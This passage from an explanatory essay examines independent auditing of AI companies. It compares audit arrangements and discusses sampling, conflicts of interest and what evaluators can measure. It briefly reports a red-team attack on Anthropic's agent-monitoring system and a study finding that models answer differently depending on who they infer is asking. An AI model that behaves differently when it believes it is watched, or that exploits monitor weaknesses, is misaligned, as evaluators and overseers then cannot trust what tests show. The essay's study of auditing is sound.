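Unlike Responsible Care, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An AI standards body without such a regulator would have to rely on persuasion to get a member to delay a valuable product.

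In the table below, "open" means that an annual duty, a registry or the idea of a standards body doesn't settle the matter by itself.

| Arrangement | Does someone other than the company choose the auditor? | Does someone else pay? | Can the auditor publish freely? | Does anyone recheck the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | No | No | Reports went to the plant and the regulator | Very little |
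| Gujarat's reformed audits | Yes | Yes | As before | Yes, a random fifth of readings |
| Ordinary contracted AI testing | No | Varies, but the company supplies the access | Often only with permission | Not routinely |
| METR at Anthropic | No | No fee, but free access and computing credits | Yes, with limited redactions | Not routinely |
| Illinois's annual audits | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| California's registry | Partly, if companies must use a listed auditor | Open | Open | Open |
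| An industry standards body | Possibly, if the body assigns auditors | Possibly, through a common fund | Open | Open |

METR's arrangement is strongest on publication and payment, and weakest on who chooses the evaluators and who rechecks their work. Anthropic could fix the first weakness by letting someone else choose from a list of qualified evaluators.

### What an AI auditor can measure

People can measure pollution and count injuries, but they can't measure the largest AI risks in the same way. In Gujarat, the second team could visit the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutant. An auditor has no instrument for determining whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this year is 0.1% or 2%. Since nobody would know which ratings of catastrophic risk were accurate, nobody could pay AI auditors for accuracy.

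An auditor can more easily check whether a company is honest about what it knows and does what it says it does. For example, Anthropic vets users who receive exemptions from its weapons filters. If it had skipped the vetting for 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one unvetted user about 95% of the time. A sample of that size would work almost as well for 100,000 exemptions as for 1,000, which partly answers Krell's objection about a team of six.

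Random sampling only works if the auditor has a complete list to choose from. An auditor who sampled only the places where Anthropic believed its filters were running could have missed the contractor platforms where they were off. Sampling also tends to miss rare events. If one record in 10,000 showed something disastrous, a sample of 60 would have less than a 1% chance of including it.

Auditors can also test some controls directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Another team could repeat such an attack, much as Gujarat's second team repeated the pollution readings. For remaining risk, auditors can at least judge whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion. METR did this when it found that Anthropic had not adequately justified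 its February rating of automated research.

Unlike a chimney, an AI model may behave differently depending on who is watching. In August, the evaluator Transluce reported that models adapted their behaviour to their inferences about the user. They tended to answer more cautiously when they classified the user as an AI company employee, although the effects were small on average. This could matter for evaluators who work inside a company, if a model classifies them as staff. The evaluators could test for this by sending the same requests from ordinary customer accounts.

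Evaluators are open about how little their tests can predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that tests become less accurate as they move from a single model to a product and then to many agents working together. But Mallen also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve a long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluations some of the industry's best evidence on safety.

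### Evaluators with friends in the industry

Evaluators have published a good deal about their conflicts of interest. METR depends on AI companies for access, and has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, also covers conflicts of interest.

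Accenture has a more ordinary commercial conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside Anthropic, but another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote the use of Anthropic's AI in business. Neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release. Duflo and colleagues note that American financial law restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting its AI.

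Banning every connection would be much harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which would make suitable people even scarcer. Random assignment was easier in Gujarat, where 18 audit firms worked under the new system in its first year and the work was similar at most plants. An AI standards body that assigned evaluators at random might often pick one that lacked the right skills.

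Giving more auditors deep access would also create more places secrets could leak from, so a company could reasonably want to limit how many people see its most valuable information. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Rechecking a small part of an evaluator's work would take fewer people than a second full audit. Another evaluator could repeat a random fifth of METR's tests at Anthropic, without telling METR in advance which ones, and publish how often the results matched. Where they didn't, the two evaluators would need to find out whether one of them had made a mistake or the model had behaved differently the second time.
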